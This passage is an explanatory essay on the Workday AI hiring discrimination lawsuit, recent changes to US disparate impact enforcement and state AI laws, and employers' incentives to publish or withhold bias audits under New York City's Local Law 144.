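In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action* explains that they shared one central question, whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on people over 40. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

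Two rulings in 2026 also went largely against Workday. In March, Lin held that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, not only employees, bring disparate impact claims (HR Dive, 2026). She dismissed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma because it contained no facts about how the software discriminated. The plaintiffs then alleged that the tools used employment gaps and medical leave patterns as proxies for illness. In June, Lin let the revised claim and claims under California law proceed, according to *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (Katsha, 2026).

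None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminate. More than 15,000 people have now joined the age claim, and in November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request to bring race, sex, age and disability claims on behalf of much larger classes. Lin will hear both matters on March 9, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments:

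- Workday made none of the hiring decisions. Each customer chooses whether to switch on the three disputed features and how to configure them.
- For the great majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the AI features ever scored or screened them.
- The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data that Workday handed over contain no ages.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

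The point about configuration is partly right. In the invented pooled audit, the same tool produced ratios of 0.90 and 0.60 because the two companies set different pass marks, so a court can't judge every employer's use of a tool from the software alone. But both companies relied on the vendor's scores, which only the vendor can correct for all its customers at once. This is a good reason to hold the vendor responsible for the scores and each employer responsible for its pass mark.

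The comparison between employers is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem. Most applications end in rejection or silence, so a biased tool would show up as a difference in success rates between older and younger applicants, which the plaintiffs' experiences can't reveal. The comparison is more relevant to whether the tool kept the plaintiffs from getting a job.

Workday also told HR Dive that its tools aren't trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That would be a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination, but the tools could still produce a disparate impact through proxies. Without applicants' ages, the central claim is hard to test. An audit under Local Law 144 wouldn't have helped, because those audits don't cover age.

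### US law in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing this kind of case. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, supported Mobley early in his lawsuit and cited its own guidance on hiring algorithms. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC later deleted that guidance. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The EEOC's enforcement plan now prioritizes disparate treatment, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*.

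The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule. Under the guidelines, an employer can justify a test that harms one group if it shows that the test is related to the job. National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines, and New York's law would still require employers to publish impact ratios.

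An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act remains one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable for automated hiring. Burrows says the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. The change in federal policy could still hurt private plaintiffs, because the EEOC could abandon its longstanding view that the age law covers applicants, which Lin found persuasive in her March ruling.

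Colorado has also scaled back its AI law. Its 2024 AI Act would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems. In May 2026, the state repealed the act before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower law focused on transparency. The new law drops the requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

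Colorado's new duties apply when a tool "materially influences" an important decision. If employers decide what counts as material, the state could repeat New York's experience. The attorney general has not finished the rules and could still define the phrase more tightly. Illinois has gone further than either. Since January 2026, it has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice, according to Cunningham and Witt.

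### A published audit as evidence

Audits and lawsuits could reinforce each other. An employer that knows it must publish its impact ratios has a reason to ask vendors for them before it buys, and to avoid tools with bad ones. If it publishes a bad ratio anyway, rejected applicants gain evidence they could hardly have gathered themselves. The ratio would help to establish the disparity, though the employer could still defend itself by arguing that the tool measures what the job requires.

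The same prospect gives employers a reason to withhold their audits. *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may consider it safer to break the city's law than to hand evidence to plaintiffs. As an invented example, if posting a ratio of 0.72 adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit, posting costs the employer $500,000 on average. Withholding the audit for a year costs at most $547,500, counting one violation a day, and only if the city notices. Posting would be cheaper only if the chance of paying the full fine were above 91%. Given the Comptroller's findings, few employers would put the risk that high.

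Higher fines and better enforcement would change this calculation. A safe harbour would too, by preventing anyone from using a published audit against the employer that posted it. But people harmed by the tool would then lose that evidence. A compromise would be to protect employers only while they correct the problem. The city could also have auditors report directly to the regulator, so that employers couldn't choose which results the regulator sees.

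Some employers may respond by giving up the tools. *Null Compliance* cites a company that said it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Whether its applicants are better off depends on how biased its recruiters are, and no law requires the company to audit its recruiters.
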